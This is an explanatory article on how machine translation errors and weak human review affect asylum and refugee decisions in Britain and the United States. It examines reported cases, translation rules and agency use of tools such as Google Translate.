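# Machine translation errors in asylum decisions and the failure of human oversight

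## How asylum decisions depend on translation, and what oversight requires

Asylum is protection that a state gives to people who cannot safely return to their own country. The 1951 Refugee Convention defines a refugee as someone with a well-founded fear of persecution because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. Many applicants make their case in a language that the deciding official does not know. Interpreters translate their speech live, and translators handle written text. Some of what applicants say or write now goes through machine translation software, which may be a dedicated service such as Google Translate or a general language model such as ChatGPT.

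A mistranslation in an asylum file can contribute to a refusal, and a refusal can send someone back to the danger they fled. The usual safeguard against software errors is a person who checks the output. For translation, this works only if someone responsible can compare the English text with the applicant's original words.

### One claim, stage by stage

Britain is a convenient example because its procedures are public and researchers have studied them closely. The anthropologist Good (2025), who has watched many hearings and written expert reports for Tamil appeals, describes them in *Interpretation, Translation, and Confusion in Refugee Status Determination Procedures*. Other countries follow much the same sequence, with different names and forms.

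| Stage | Where words change language | Who can follow both sides |
|---|---|---|
| First contact (screening) | Questions and answers pass through an interpreter onto a form | The interpreter |
| Written statement and documents | A solicitor writes English from interpreted answers; someone translates the supporting papers | The interpreter or translator, and any solicitor who shares the language |
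| Main interview | Every question and every answer | The interpreter, and sometimes a second one whom the applicant's adviser brings |
| Transcript | Nowhere: the officer types only the English | Nobody, without the audio recording |
| Decision letter | The applicant has to find someone to translate it | Whoever the applicant finds |
| Appeal | Testimony passes through a court interpreter | The court interpreter, who has not seen the file |

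At screening, officials from the Home Office, the British interior ministry, collect basic personal details. Interpreters translate the answers and help shorten them to fit the small boxes on the form. UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, audited this stage in 2021 and early 2022. Staff routinely left "central aspects" of the interview to interpreters, according to the Jersey Evening Post's account of the agency's report, *Asylum Screening in the UK* (2023). The Home Office replied that it had since made significant improvements.

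In the United States, the question itself can be the first obstacle, because an asylum seeker's answer can miss the legal point even when every word in the exchange is correct. An asylum officer has to establish whether a detained person has a "credible fear" of persecution, which official Spanish renders as *temor creíble*. The Regulatory Review's *Lost in Translation in Immigration Detention* summarises research by the law professors Kif Augustine-Adams and D. Carolina Núñez, who found that the phrase barely exists in ordinary Spanish. The word *temor* most often appears beside *Dios* (God) and suggests reverence more than danger. One woman in their study had campaigned against a dam, which fits the legal category of political opinion, but she regarded it as a personal matter.

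Applicants also put their account in writing, usually with a solicitor and an interpreter. Under British tribunal rules in force since November 2024, an English statement from someone who does not understand English needs a signed confirmation that the interpreter read it back to them. Under the Home Office's guidance for interviewing staff, *Asylum interviews (accessible)* (2025), officers should suspend an interview if the applicant indicates that nobody read the whole statement back.

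Supporting documents get less protection. The applicant has to supply an English translation of any foreign-language letter, warrant or certificate, but the translator needs no particular qualification. Officers may ask where the translation came from and how the applicant knows it is accurate. An applicant who cannot pay a translator can paste a letter into a free app, and the result may look like any other translation in the file.

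The main interview usually takes two to three hours and is mostly held by video. The Home Office's *Interpreter code of conduct and guidance* (2026) requires interpreters to keep as close to verbatim as English allows and bans them from using any form of AI during an assignment, so live interpreting in these interviews is officially still done by humans. It often falls short of the code. UNHCR staff observed interviews and audited files in late 2024 and early 2025 for *Asylum Interviews in the UK* (2026). They found interpreting problems in half of the interviews they observed, according to the summary in EIN's *UNHCR publishes audit of Home Office asylum interviews, calls for improvements*. Some interpreters summarised answers instead of translating them in full, or had their own exchanges with the applicant.

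The officer types the transcript in English while the applicant and interpreter speak, so it contains the interpreter's words and, apart from some names, none of the applicant's. Sometimes the transcript is only the officer's notes, according to a University of Birmingham pilot study, *Asylum interviews in the UK*. Applicants receive a copy, but officers go through it with them only in exceptional circumstances and must refuse any request to play back the recording.

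That recording is often the only place where the applicant's original words survive. The government's page *Claim asylum in the UK* tells applicants that they will receive a copy, but under the staff guidance they get one on request, by post on a USB stick. Their adviser can obtain it through an online portal.

If the officer refuses the claim, a letter sets out the reasons. Bolt (2020), then the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, found in *An inspection of the Home Office's use of language services* that the Home Office issued these letters in English only. An applicant who needed an interpreter to answer the officer's questions therefore needs one again to learn why the officer refused the claim.

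Most refused applicants can appeal to an immigration judge. Good observes that lawyers rarely challenge the interpreting during the hearing, partly because there is seldom an independent person present who knows the language. Further appeals concern points of law. Applicants rarely attend them and the courts normally provide no interpreter, so lawyers and judges argue over English documents that no longer show earlier ambiguities.

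### Why small discrepancies matter

Asylum decisions depend heavily on credibility assessment, the decision-maker's judgement of whether to believe the applicant's account, because there is often no other direct evidence. Officers and judges compare the screening form, the statement, the interview and the court testimony with one another. According to Good, most refusal letters rest on alleged inconsistencies or on a conflict with published information about the country. Yet five or more interpreters have frequently worked on a case by the time it reaches a judge, and two competent interpreters can translate the same words into different English.

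Good watched a Tamil man being cross-examined about when he arrived in Colombo. The man gave the date as 21 September 1999. The government's representative pointed out that he had said August in his interview. The man then said August, went back to September, and finally said he must have forgotten. The Tamil month of Avani runs from mid-August to mid-September. If one interpreter translated Avani as August and another as September, he may have given the same date every time. Nobody at the hearing explained this to the judge, although the man's solicitor was present and spoke Tamil.

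In another case the Home Office disbelieved a fourteen-year-old boy partly because he could not say whether an uncle was his mother's relative or his father's. Tamil has no word as broad as "uncle", so the boy must have used one of three narrower terms, each of which would have conveyed what kind of relative the man was. The interpreter lost that information by translating the term as "uncle", and the Home Office then held its absence against the boy in the refusal letter.

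Some rules address these problems. Under the current interpreter code, interpreters leave dates in the applicant's own calendar unless the officer asks for a conversion. This helps if the officer knows that Avani, for example, is a Tamil month. Officers must also give applicants the chance to explain significant contradictions. EIN reports that UNHCR found 27 of 60 interviews ended with credibility questions unresolved, and that officials decided 17 of those cases without a further interview. UNHCR warned of refusals to people who need protection and grants to people who do not qualify. Even when an officer raises a contradiction, they do so through an interpreter, so an applicant who hears only their own language cannot tell that an English word caused the problem.

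### How machine translation works, and why fluent output can be wrong

Modern machine translation relies on a neural network, a program with a very large set of adjustable numbers. The program breaks the source sentence into words or pieces of words. For each word that it could write next in English, it calculates a probability, given the source sentence and the English written so far. It adds a likely word and repeats the calculation until the sentence is complete. If *x* is the source and *y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃ are the successive words of the output, the probability of the whole translation is

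P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × P(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

Developers train a dedicated translation system on large collections of texts paired with human translations, adjusting its parameters until it gives those translations a high probability. A general language model also generates a translation one word at a time, with the source text in its prompt, but it has learned mainly from ordinary text, much of it in English.

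A translation has two separate qualities: fluency, which is how natural the English sounds, and adequacy, which is how well it keeps the meaning of the source. Training improves both, but at different rates. Because the network has processed enormous amounts of English, almost everything it produces reads well. Adequacy depends on how much material in the source language it has learned from, which is a particular problem for low-resource languages, those with little digital text or recorded speech to train on.

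A woman's handwritten statement might contain a sentence that means "I left the village before the soldiers came back", in which her word for "before" is a dialect form that hardly occurs in the training data. If the network gave "after" a probability of 50 per cent and "before" 45 per cent, it would write "I left the village after the soldiers came back." The English is faultless, and nothing on the page shows how close the choice was. The error is critical because it changes a fact that could determine the decision. The translated statement places her in the village with the soldiers, but in her interview she will explain that she had already gone.

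A human translator could make the same mistake, but has other ways to avoid it. Translators can work out the meaning of an unfamiliar sentence from its words and their order, even when it describes a pencil that stands up and starts talking, the example in *How neural machine translation works*. They can also ask the writer what she meant. Translation software ordinarily returns a translation without indicating any uncertainty.

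Readers who do not know the source language can judge a translation only by its English. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher et al., 2025) reviews research in which clumsy wording lowered people's trust more than wrong meaning did, although wrong meaning can mislead them more. People also use fluency as a shortcut for judging the whole translation, according to research cited in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025). Legal training does not seem to prevent misplaced trust. In a survey discussed in *AI Literacy for Legal Translation* (2026), Polish legal practitioners placed great trust in generic machine translation and showed little awareness of its risks.

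### Explanation, contestation and human review

Explanation means that the person affected learns why the decision was made, in a language they understand and in enough detail to respond. If software translated the evidence, they learn that too. Contestation means that the person can learn of an error, prove it and have the decision changed. Human review means that someone checks the AI output and has the knowledge, time and authority to correct it.

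The woman in the example might receive a letter refusing her claim because her two accounts of the soldiers conflict. Nothing in the letter would indicate that the conflict arose in translation, so she may spend her appeal defending her memory. If she discovers the mistake, she needs the original page and a competent translator to prove it. She may then have to persuade a court that the error was material, meaning it could have changed the outcome.

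A reviewer could spare her all this by catching the word "after". For that, four conditions have to hold together.

The reviewer needs access to the source. If a helper pasted the woman's text into an app and filed only the English, the reviewer has nothing to compare it with. The problem is harder to spot when translation happens inside another task, which Carpuat and colleagues call covert translation. When an official asks a language model for an English summary of a foreign-language statement, the model translates and condenses it in one step, leaving no intermediate English text to check.

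The reviewer also has to be able to read the source. Even if the handwritten page is in the file, an officer who can read only the translation has no reason to order a second one when the translated sentence is grammatical and plausible. Knowing the language is not always enough either. The Tamil-speaking solicitor said nothing about the calendar.

Time is the third condition. A bilingual reviewer with an hour for forty pages might check the names and dates, skim the rest and accept "after" without checking it. British asylum staff already work under such pressure, and some told UNHCR that timely decisions were taking priority over good ones. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises government spending, reported in December 2025 that 42 per cent of sampled asylum decisions had "significant or fail errors", according to the Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure*. That figure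 covers errors of every kind and suggests that existing checks miss many of them even when everything is in English.

Finally, the reviewer needs authority to change the result. Someone may know the right word but have no power to replace it, as can happen under the Home Office guidance on disputes between interpreters. An adviser may bring an interpreter to the interview, and that interpreter may object to the Home Office interpreter's translation. If the two cannot agree, the officer records the disagreement and must rely on the Home Office interpreter unless the other can prove similar expertise. The adviser may still send in evidence after the interview.

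### What the evidence cannot settle

Human interpreters and translators also make mistakes, and a discrepancy in a file is not enough to tell whether a person or a program caused it. Good's examples all involve human interpreters, and in most of them the interpreter made a defensible choice. A fair test of software would compare it with the language help that applicants actually get. For some languages, there may be none. Bolt found that the Home Office's database listed no interpreter for Rohingya in 2019.

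Agencies seldom record when a translation was done by software. For *Uses of AI Translation in UK Public Service Contexts*, Vieira (2024) surveyed 2,520 British professionals in health and social care, legal services, emergency services and the police. A third had used machine translation at work, often through public websites on their own devices, so employers can be unaware of it. Few had heard it mentioned in training. The respondents came from a paid online panel and the survey did not single out asylum staff, so it doesn't show how common the practice is at the Home Office.

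Records of language problems in general are hardly better. Between 2016-17 and 2018-19, applicants appealed against 40,584 British asylum decisions, and judges allowed 16,553 of the appeals. The Home Office could not tell Bolt how many had cited language or comprehension. Machine errors are usually found only when someone who knows both languages happens to compare the texts, so the number of known cases is a poor guide to how often errors occur.

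## Two mistranslated claims in the United States, from Pashto and Brazilian Portuguese

Reporters have described two American asylum cases in which a translator reviewed the applicant's papers and blamed translation software for the errors. In one, an Afghan woman who spoke Pashto lost her claim over the difference between "I" and "we". In the other, a Brazilian man known by the pseudonym Carlos, who could not read, filed an asylum form in broken English from a detention centre. A third, shorter story concerns a Spanish-speaking woman and the phrase *mi jefe*. All three reached the press through Respond Crisis Translation, a network of more than 2,500 translators who help migrants and asylum seekers. The reports appeared in 2023, but the Afghan and Brazilian cases date from 2020 or just before, before ChatGPT existed.

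### "I" and "we" in a Pashto statement

The fullest account is Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023), which describes a woman who fled Afghanistan and applied for asylum in the United States. In her first interviews, she said she had gone through a particular event alone. Her written application seemed to refer to other people being with her, and a judge rejected her claim because of the discrepancy. In 2020, Uma Mirkhail, who translates Afghan languages for Respond, was working with the woman and found that an automated translation tool had changed "I" to "we" in the application.

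Rest of World did not report what the event was, which tool was involved or who used it. It also did not explain how Mirkhail knew that software, and not a person, had made the change.

If the Pashto meant "I hid in the orchard until morning", the translation "We hid in the orchard until morning" is still faultless English, like "after the soldiers came back" in the earlier example. It also raises questions the woman cannot answer, such as who the others were and where they are now.

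The error was easiest to catch before anyone filed the statement. If somebody had read the English back to the woman in Pashto, she would have heard "we" and could have objected. Once the statement was in the file, anyone who read English could see the mismatch, but it cast more doubt on the woman's honesty than on the translation. To rule out a translation error, a judge would have needed a second translator and the Pashto text, if anyone had kept it. Asking the woman again would not have settled the matter, because her answer that she was alone was what contradicted the document. Mirkhail compared the Pashto with the English only after the denial.

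A later post by Respond Crisis Translation, *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions*, credits its translators with winning this case and the other two, but does not explain whether the woman won on appeal or through a fresh application. It adds that the software had changed every "I" in her affidavit to "we". If that is right, the English should have looked odd even to someone who knew no Pashto, since few people write "we were born" or "our husband" in a personal statement. Such a regular pattern would also point to software, because a human translator is unlikely to get the same pronoun wrong every time.

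### How Pashto marks the speaker

Pashto has separate words for "I" and "we". *PronType*, part of the Universal Dependencies project to describe the grammar of many languages in a common format, gives *zë* for "I" and *muǧ* or *munǧ* for "we". Verb endings usually mark the difference too. With the endings in the project's *Pashto verbal system*, "I write" is *likëm* and "we write" is *liku*. Translating a Pashto "I" as "we" is wrong, whereas the Tamil month Avani could defensibly be translated as either August or September.

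In the past tense, Pashto gives fewer clues to whether a speaker means "I" or "we". When a past-tense verb has an object, the verb agrees with the object instead of the person acting, according to *UD for Pashto*, and "I" takes the form *mâ*. A language-learning blog post, Transparent Language's *Ergative construction in Pashto* (2019), gives the example *Ma da ketab wolwust*, "I read this book", in which the verb agrees with the book. "We read this book" would have the same verb, so only the pronoun shows whether one person or several read it. Pashto also has short, unstressed pronouns, *me* for "I" and *mu* for "we", which differ by a single letter in Pashto script.

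Asylum statements mostly describe past events, so many of their sentences may depend on one short word to show whether the speaker acted alone. If software mistranslates that word, the verb contains nothing that would correct the error.

The Pashto word *mâ* ("I") could also be mistranslated because its spelling, ما, means "we" in Persian, including Dari, the variety spoken in Afghanistan. Software trained on much more Persian than Pashto, or set to the wrong language, might in principle output the Persian meaning, though this would affect only some sentences. This explanation is a guess from the grammar, which shows that the error is possible but not that it is likely. None of the published accounts quotes the woman's Pashto or names the tool, so the guess cannot be tested.

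### Carlos's asylum form

Carlos fled gang activity in Brazil after his son was murdered in front of him. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that detains and deports migrants, held him for six months in Calexico, California. He spoke Portuguese and could not read. He later said that for months he could not communicate with officials or even other detainees.

Two published accounts differ on how Carlos came to use translation software. *The Automation of Deportation?* (Browning, 2025), by a retired Texas appeals judge, retells the Guardian's version. In it, well-meaning staff at the centre, who spoke only English and Spanish, tried to understand Carlos with a translation tool, but it could not handle his regional dialect. In a 2023 phone interview, Carlos told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that he had filled out his asylum paperwork with a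 tablet's voice recorder and a machine translation app.

Both versions may be true. Staff could have used one tool for conversation and given Carlos another for the form, or they could have handed him the tablet and helped him use it. Who operated the software affects who was responsible for checking the translation. If staff did, someone who could read English was there when the translation appeared, but if Carlos worked alone, nobody who could read the text saw it before it left the room.

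Voice translation of this kind usually transcribes the speech into written Portuguese, then translates the text into English. A speaker who can read Portuguese may spot a transcription error on the screen and repeat the sentence. Carlos could not read the text, so an error would have gone straight into the translation.

The form gave the wrong home city and state. He came from Belo Horizonte, which the English text gave as "beautiful horizon", the literal meaning of the name. His dialect cannot explain that mistake, because the software must have had the right words and then translated a name it should have left alone.

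Elsewhere the software left an ordinary word untranslated. Where the form asked what he had suffered, the answer began "YES THE GANGUE DO BURACAO TO SHOOT DEAD MY SON". *Gangue* is Portuguese for "gang". The answer went on to mention a slap "IN THE POLICE", which could mean that officers hit him or that somebody hit him at a police station. An asylum judge would want to know which, because a claim about a criminal gang depends partly on whether the applicant could have turned to the police for protection.

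Samara Zuza, a Respond translator who had worked with Carlos for three years, told Context that the form also contained reversed sentences and that this version went to the court. Much of the damage was obvious without any knowledge of Portuguese, whereas the Pashto error could not be spotted without knowing the source language. Staff who handled the form, the government's lawyer and the judge could all have seen that "beautiful horizon" was a strange name for a city and that the description of the killing was barely English. They could have stopped and found a Portuguese speaker to correct it. Neither account mentions anyone in the system doing so before Zuza became involved.

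She thinks the first attempts to get him released failed because of the errors. ICE released him in May 2020, after the two had begun working together. The timing fits her explanation, but by then Carlos also had someone who could speak for him, which may have helped regardless of what was on the form. When Context spoke to him, he was living in Massachusetts and applying for US residency. People granted asylum can apply for residency, so this is consistent with Respond's statement that he won his case, though Context did not report that he was granted asylum.

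### "Mi jefe"

Few details of the Spanish case are known. Al-Sibai's *ICE Is Using Busted Translation AI That Can't Understand Detainees* reports that Respond's founder, Ariel Koren, described it to the Guardian. A woman who wanted to escape her abusive father called him *mi jefe*, which literally means "my boss" but which some Spanish speakers use informally for their father. The software translated it as "my boss", and her application was refused.

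Spanish is one of the languages with the most training text, so a shortage of data is a poor explanation for the error. In most of that text *jefe* means "boss", and a program that picks the most probable English word will normally choose it. That translation is wrong here only because of who the woman was talking about.

The mistranslation changed her claim substantially, from violence at home to violence at work. If she had said "father" in an interview, that account would also have contradicted the translation. Neither Al-Sibai nor Browning, who also retells the case, explains whether she was refused for inconsistency or because abuse by an employer did not support her claim.

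This was in principle the easiest of the three errors to catch, because Spanish speakers are common in the American immigration system, though a Spanish speaker would still have needed to know the informal meaning or ask the woman whom she meant. An English-speaking reader might have become suspicious if the rest of the statement was set in a family home. Translating the English back into Spanish would not have revealed the error, because "my boss" becomes *mi jefe* again. Respond says its translators got the refusal reversed, but the published accounts give no date and do not say who first noticed the mistake.

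### How strong the evidence is

The decisions, original statements and machine output in these cases are not public. Context asked the Department of Justice and ICE for comment, but neither replied, so the translators' versions cannot be checked against an official account.

Later retellings have added to the confusion because they differ on basic facts. The "I" and "we" story, or one very like it, appears in a PBS News Hour television report, *Translation technology jeopardizes Afghan asylum-seekers* (2023), and in a second post by Respond Crisis Translation, *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims*. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists it as incident 532, *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims*. A later commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, uses it as an example.

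| Account | Applicant's language | When | Who used the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of World | Pashto | Mirkhail found the error in 2020 | Not stated |
| PBS News Hour | Dari | "Recent", as of May 2023 | Not stated |
| Respond Crisis Translation, on the Rest of World article | Not stated for the rejected claim | "In the past year" | Not stated for the rejected claim |
| Respond Crisis Translation, on the Guardian article | Not stated | Not stated | Implies the US government |
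| AI Incident Database | Pashto | 20 June 2020 | US Citizenship and Immigration Services |
| Lowy Institute | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The PBS version may describe a second case, or the same case with the language and date changed in the retelling. If it is a second case, the error is harder to explain by grammar, because Dari verbs show whether the subject is "I" or "we" in both the past and present tenses.

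The Incident Database entry includes details that its only listed source, the Rest of World article, does not support. The article gives the year but no day, and does not say that US Citizenship and Immigration Services ran the tool. It mentions the agency because its officers had instructions to use Google Translate when checking applicants' social media. The entry also says an agency denied the claim, but Rest of World says a judge did.

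Accounts of Carlos's case also differ. *Machine Translation at the Border*, a summary of the Guardian's reporting, says he was detained because software garbled his asylum application. In both of the fuller accounts, he was already in detention when the form was filled out.

The most important missing fact is who used the software. In its post on the Guardian article, Respond blames the government's growing reliance on machine translation, but in the Pashto case the user could equally have been a contractor, an aid organisation, a lawyer or a relative. People helping applicants do use such tools. Koren told Context about lawyers who missed a crucial detail in a woman's account of domestic abuse because their translation app kept breaking down and they ran out of time. If officials introduced the "we" in the Pashto case, the government created the contradiction it then held against the applicant.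 If a helper did, the mistake was in evidence she had submitted, and she would have had to explain why she had signed it.

Respond's translators can read both languages and work on troubled cases, so they are the people most likely to find such errors, but they also see an unrepresentative set of files. The organisation has a stake in the issue, since it does not use machine translation, argues that the technology is putting translators out of work, and raises money from the public. This does not mean that its accounts are wrong, but no outsider has published a check of the documents.

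Other organisations do support the general claim that software made errors of this kind. Damian Harris-Hernandez, a co-founder of the Refugee Translation Project in New York, told Rest of World that machine translation is a particular problem for handwritten personal statements, which may be imperfectly written and contain idioms that make no sense when taken literally. Multilingual Connections, a company near Chicago that uses machine translation with human checking, tested machine translation on extracts from law enforcement interviews. "A lot of it is nonsense," its production director told Context. Responding to the criticism, Google's spokesperson said that the company tests its translation service rigorously and that all 133 languages it then supported met a high standard. None of the accounts identifies Google Translate as the tool used in the Pashto case.

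Errors in public texts get corrected much faster. In April 2023, the German embassy to Afghanistan posted a tweet in Pashto condemning the Taliban's ban on women working. Native speakers quickly ridiculed it, some claiming that not one sentence was legible, and the embassy deleted it. Rest of World does not say whether software produced the text. The Afghan woman's statement had far fewer readers, and apparently none of them compared it with her Pashto until she had lost her case.

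Even if Mirkhail was right about the pronoun, the software caused the denial of the woman's claim only if the judge relied on that discrepancy, as Rest of World reports, and would probably have decided differently without it. Her later success is some support for the second condition, but it would be stronger support if Respond had said what else changed between the two decisions, such as new evidence or a better-prepared statement.

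### Where the 40 per cent figure comes from

Articles about these cases often say that 40 per cent of Afghan asylum cases have problems with machine translation. The figure seems to come from Muhammed Yaseen, a member of Respond's Afghan team, who told Rest of World that if "we rely on machines", he expected at least 40 per cent of decisions on refugees' asylum applications to be incorrect. He said the several tools he had tried could not translate some Dari dialect words for relatives, or military ranks, which can be vital to the claim of a soldier who fought alongside American forces.

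This was a forecast about a hypothetical situation, and he introduced it with "I really feel". Respond's own post on the article quoted him without those words or the word "expecting", which made the forecast sound more like a finding.

A few months later Koren told Context that a translator in the group had estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40 per cent of the Afghan asylum cases he had worked on. She did not name him, so this could be a separate estimate, but it is more likely a different version of Yaseen's figure. Browning repeats Koren's version in his law review article.

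The two versions measure different things. Yaseen's forecast means that at least 40 out of 100 applications would end in the wrong decision if everyone depended on software. Koren's version means that 40 out of 100 real cases had some problem, which might be as minor as a misspelt name that somebody quickly corrected. Neither version comes with a number of cases, a definition of "problem" or a record of which tools people used.

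Respond may have had the files needed for a proper count. Its post on the Rest of World article mentions 900 cases translated by the Afghan team, and machine translation errors that led to the rejection of "at least one Afghan refugee" in the previous year. One known rejection is consistent with the 40 per cent estimate, since most problems would not end in a refusal and many would never come to light. To calculate an error rate, someone would have to compare the machine translations in a random sample of those files with the originals and record which errors changed a fact that mattered to the claim.

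## Google Translate in US refugee vetting, and the rules on certified translation

The published accounts of the Pashto and Brazilian cases don't make clear who ran the software. In refugee vetting, however, a government document shows that US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that handles refugee admissions and many asylum claims, told some of its officers to translate refugees' social media posts with free websites such as Google Translate. Yet when an applicant submits a document in a foreign language, the same agency requires a full English translation and a certificate from the translator.

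### The instructions to officers

The International Refugee Assistance Project, a legal aid group, obtained the manual through a public records request. Yeganeh Torbati described it in September 2019 in ProPublica's *Google Says Google Translate Can't Replace Human Translators*. The manual is undated, and USCIS blacked out much of it. It covers only "follow-to-join" refugees, whose spouse or parent already has refugee status in the United States, so it is not evidence of how asylum interviews worked. The country admitted 1,679 follow-to-join refugees in 2017, about 3 per cent of all refugee admissions. USCIS did not tell ProPublica whether officers vetted other refugees in the same way or were still using the manual.

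Splinter's *Federal Immigration Office Using Google Translate To Investigate Immigrants' Social Media Posts* quotes the appendix in which USCIS called the free services of Google, Yahoo and Bing "the most efficient approach" to foreign-language content and listed the steps for using Google Translate.

ProPublica describes only one check on the translation, the officer's own judgement. USCIS conceded in the manual that the websites might "occasionally" be inadequate for dialect or colloquial language, and left officers to decide whether to request an expert translation. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, pointed out that an officer who does not know the language is unlikely to realise that a post needs an expert translation. Most people write colloquially on social media, so the websites could be inadequate for much of the material.

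ProPublica asked language professors to compare Google's translations of casual tweets with their own. In one tweet, an Urdu speaker recalled getting plenty of spankings and plenty of love from their parents. Google translated this as "The beating is too big and the love is too windy", which any officer would recognise as garbled. Its translation of a Persian tweet was more likely to mislead. The tweet mocked Iranian officials whose relatives live in the West by asking whose child lives in America, which Google translated as "When will you taste America?" That sentence is grammatical, and an officer looking for threats could mistake it for one. The examples show how such errors arise, but they are a few selected tweets from 2019 and can't be used to estimate how often errors occur or how well current software performs.

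A draft internal USCIS review of a pilot vetting programme had already found that automatic translation "was not sufficient". In June 2016, reviewers of another pilot concluded that two cases with potentially damaging posts needed someone with native Arabic and knowledge of the region's culture, religion and terrorism.

When ProPublica asked about the translation tools, a USCIS spokeswoman said that reviewing public social media posts was "a common sense measure" to strengthen vetting. Google did not answer questions about vetting, but it tells users that its service is not meant to replace human translators. It also recommends a disclaimer that translated text may be inaccurate, according to The Register's *US immigration uses Google Translate to scan people's social media* (2019). Microsoft, which owns Bing, had "nothing to share". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called the officials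 naive, and Sheida Dayani, who teaches Persian at Harvard, said the tools were the "absolute wrong technology" for important immigration decisions.

The government had promised that social media information "by itself" would not be a basis for refusing a refugee. Fox News traces that wording to a 2017 report by the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees USCIS. Under that promise, a mistranslated post could still be the deciding factor against someone the officer already doubted.

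### What applicants must certify

Under 8 CFR 103.2(b)(3) (eCFR, *Submission and adjudication of benefit requests*), the translator of a document sent to USCIS must certify that the English is complete and accurate, and that they are competent to translate from the original language. The Justice Department's immigration courts have a similar rule, 8 CFR 1003.33 (eCFR, *Translation of documents*), which requires a signed statement that the translation is true and accurate "to the best of the translator's abilities". The courts' rule dates from 1994, before free online translation existed. Both rules were still in force in June 2026.

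The certificate is a promise, and nobody has to test the translator before accepting it. MIT's *Translations*, its advice to international students and staff, explains that the translator need not be a professional. A friend or even the applicant can translate the document, as long as someone else who understands both texts certifies it.

Neither regulation mentions software. A bilingual friend could put a letter through Google Translate, correct the result against the original and truthfully sign the certificate. Someone who cannot read the original could not honestly sign it. The certificate therefore gives the officer or judge the name of a person who claims to be able to compare the two texts.

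The rules have a gap when the applicant never writes anything in their own language. The asylum form must be in English. If an applicant speaks into an app and files only the English output, as Carlos may have done, there is no foreign-language document, so these rules as worded don't require a certificate. Applicants to USCIS still sign under penalty of perjury that their request and all the evidence with it are true and correct.

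Applicants with a lawyer may depend on the lawyer's choice of translation tool. Browning argues that lawyers' own use of generative AI may endanger asylum seekers even more than the agencies' use of AI. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, lawyers should understand the benefits and risks of relevant technology. He asks whether a lawyer who avoids a useful translation tool is representing the client competently, and whether one who ignores the tool's limits is acting ethically. He does not answer either question directly, but he insists that human translators should check machine translations for mistakes.

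Much of Browning's evidence about lawyers concerns a different failure, filing briefs that cite court cases ChatGPT invented. That is easier to prevent, because any lawyer can look up a citation. A lawyer who does not read Dari has to find someone who does to check a machine translation of a Dari statement, which reduces the saving that made the software attractive.

Disclosing the use of translation software can also count against applicants. Browning cites two Canadian immigration cases in which decision-makers treated a couple's use of translation tools as a sign that their relationship might not be genuine.

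### When only one side's translation has a certificate

Suppose a woman with an application before USCIS had posted the Persian tweet, and an officer vetted her as the manual described. The translation requirements for her tweet would depend on who put it in the file.

| | She files the tweet as evidence | An officer finds the tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Who translates it | Anyone, if a competent translator certifies the result | A free website |
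| Who vouches for the English | The translator who signs the certificate | Nobody, unless the officer asks for an expert |
| What the file contains | The Persian and the full English | Whatever the officer chose to save |
| If the English is wrong | She can compare it with the Persian before filing | She first has to learn that the translation exists |

If USCIS plans to refuse her because of damaging information she does not know about, the regulation requires it to tell her and let her respond. She may also inspect the record behind the decision, with exceptions for classified information. But the regulation does not specifically require USCIS to show her the original Persian or tell her that software translated it.

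Her chances then depend on whether the notice identifies the tweet. If it includes a link, she can find her joke and submit a certified translation. If it mentions only a threatening post about America, she may not know which post it is. After a formal notice of intent to deny, she has at most thirty days to reply, and USCIS cannot extend the deadline. If she identifies the tweet in time, the difference in the rules helps her, because the officer can weigh her certified translation against a website's uncertified one.

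The tweet might also influence the decision without being cited as a reason. An officer who has read "When will you taste America?" may ask harder questions and believe fewer of her answers, and might then cite only those answers in the refusal. Refugees abroad can request a review if the government rejects them, but advocates told ProPublica that refugees usually get little detail about why they were rejected.

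In immigration court, the certificate rule applies to any party that offers a foreign-language document, including the government's lawyers. But if they offered only an officer's English report about the tweet, the wording of the rule would not clearly require a certificate, and the woman's lawyer would have to ask for the original Persian text.

The linguist Susan Berk-Seligson made a similar point about courtroom interpreting in 1990, arguing that a bilingual transcript is the only accurate way to assess whether interpreters have translated questions and answers faithfully (quoted in Everett 2023). Such transcripts are expensive for speech, but a screenshot would be enough for a social media post.

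A court that knows machine translation was used can throw out the resulting evidence, as a federal judge did in a Kansas criminal case. In 2017 a highway patrol trooper used Google Translate to ask a Mexican driver in Spanish for permission to search his car. The judge excluded the evidence after finding that the driver had not fully understood the trooper.

### Live translation and the federal AI inventory

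Immigration agencies also use translation software to talk to people face to face. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has its own app, CBP Translate. The app uses Google Cloud translations, according to *Faulty Translations Jeopardize Asylum Applications*, a newsletter's summary of 2023 Guardian reporting. In 2024 a CBP official told FedScoop that border agents also used Google Translate.

Browning writes that CBP Translate handles only English, Spanish and Haitian Creole. *Deportation by Language*, by the law scholar Becker (2026), lists the same three languages for CBP One, a different app that asylum seekers used to book border appointments. Browning may have confused the two.

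The Department of Homeland Security's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) records whether each of the department's AI systems might affect people's rights or safety and, if so, what officials were doing about the risks. Immigration Impact counted 105 immigration uses, of which the department labelled 27 "rights-impacting".

The department did not give that label to a live translation tool that ICE was developing. According to Just Security, this was partly because staff would not use the tool "alone" for materials vital to someone's rights or benefits. Just Security replied that agents would probably use it to explain rights and deadlines. The department also withheld the label from ICE tools that translate and extract information from emails and phones, because a human reviews the output. The value of that review depends partly on whether the reviewer can read the original.

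In 2025 a single "high-impact" category replaced the separate rights and safety labels, according to DHS AI Explorer, a website that presents the inventory data. An AI system is high-impact if officials may use its output as a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. Such systems require testing before use, staff training, monitoring and a way to appeal.

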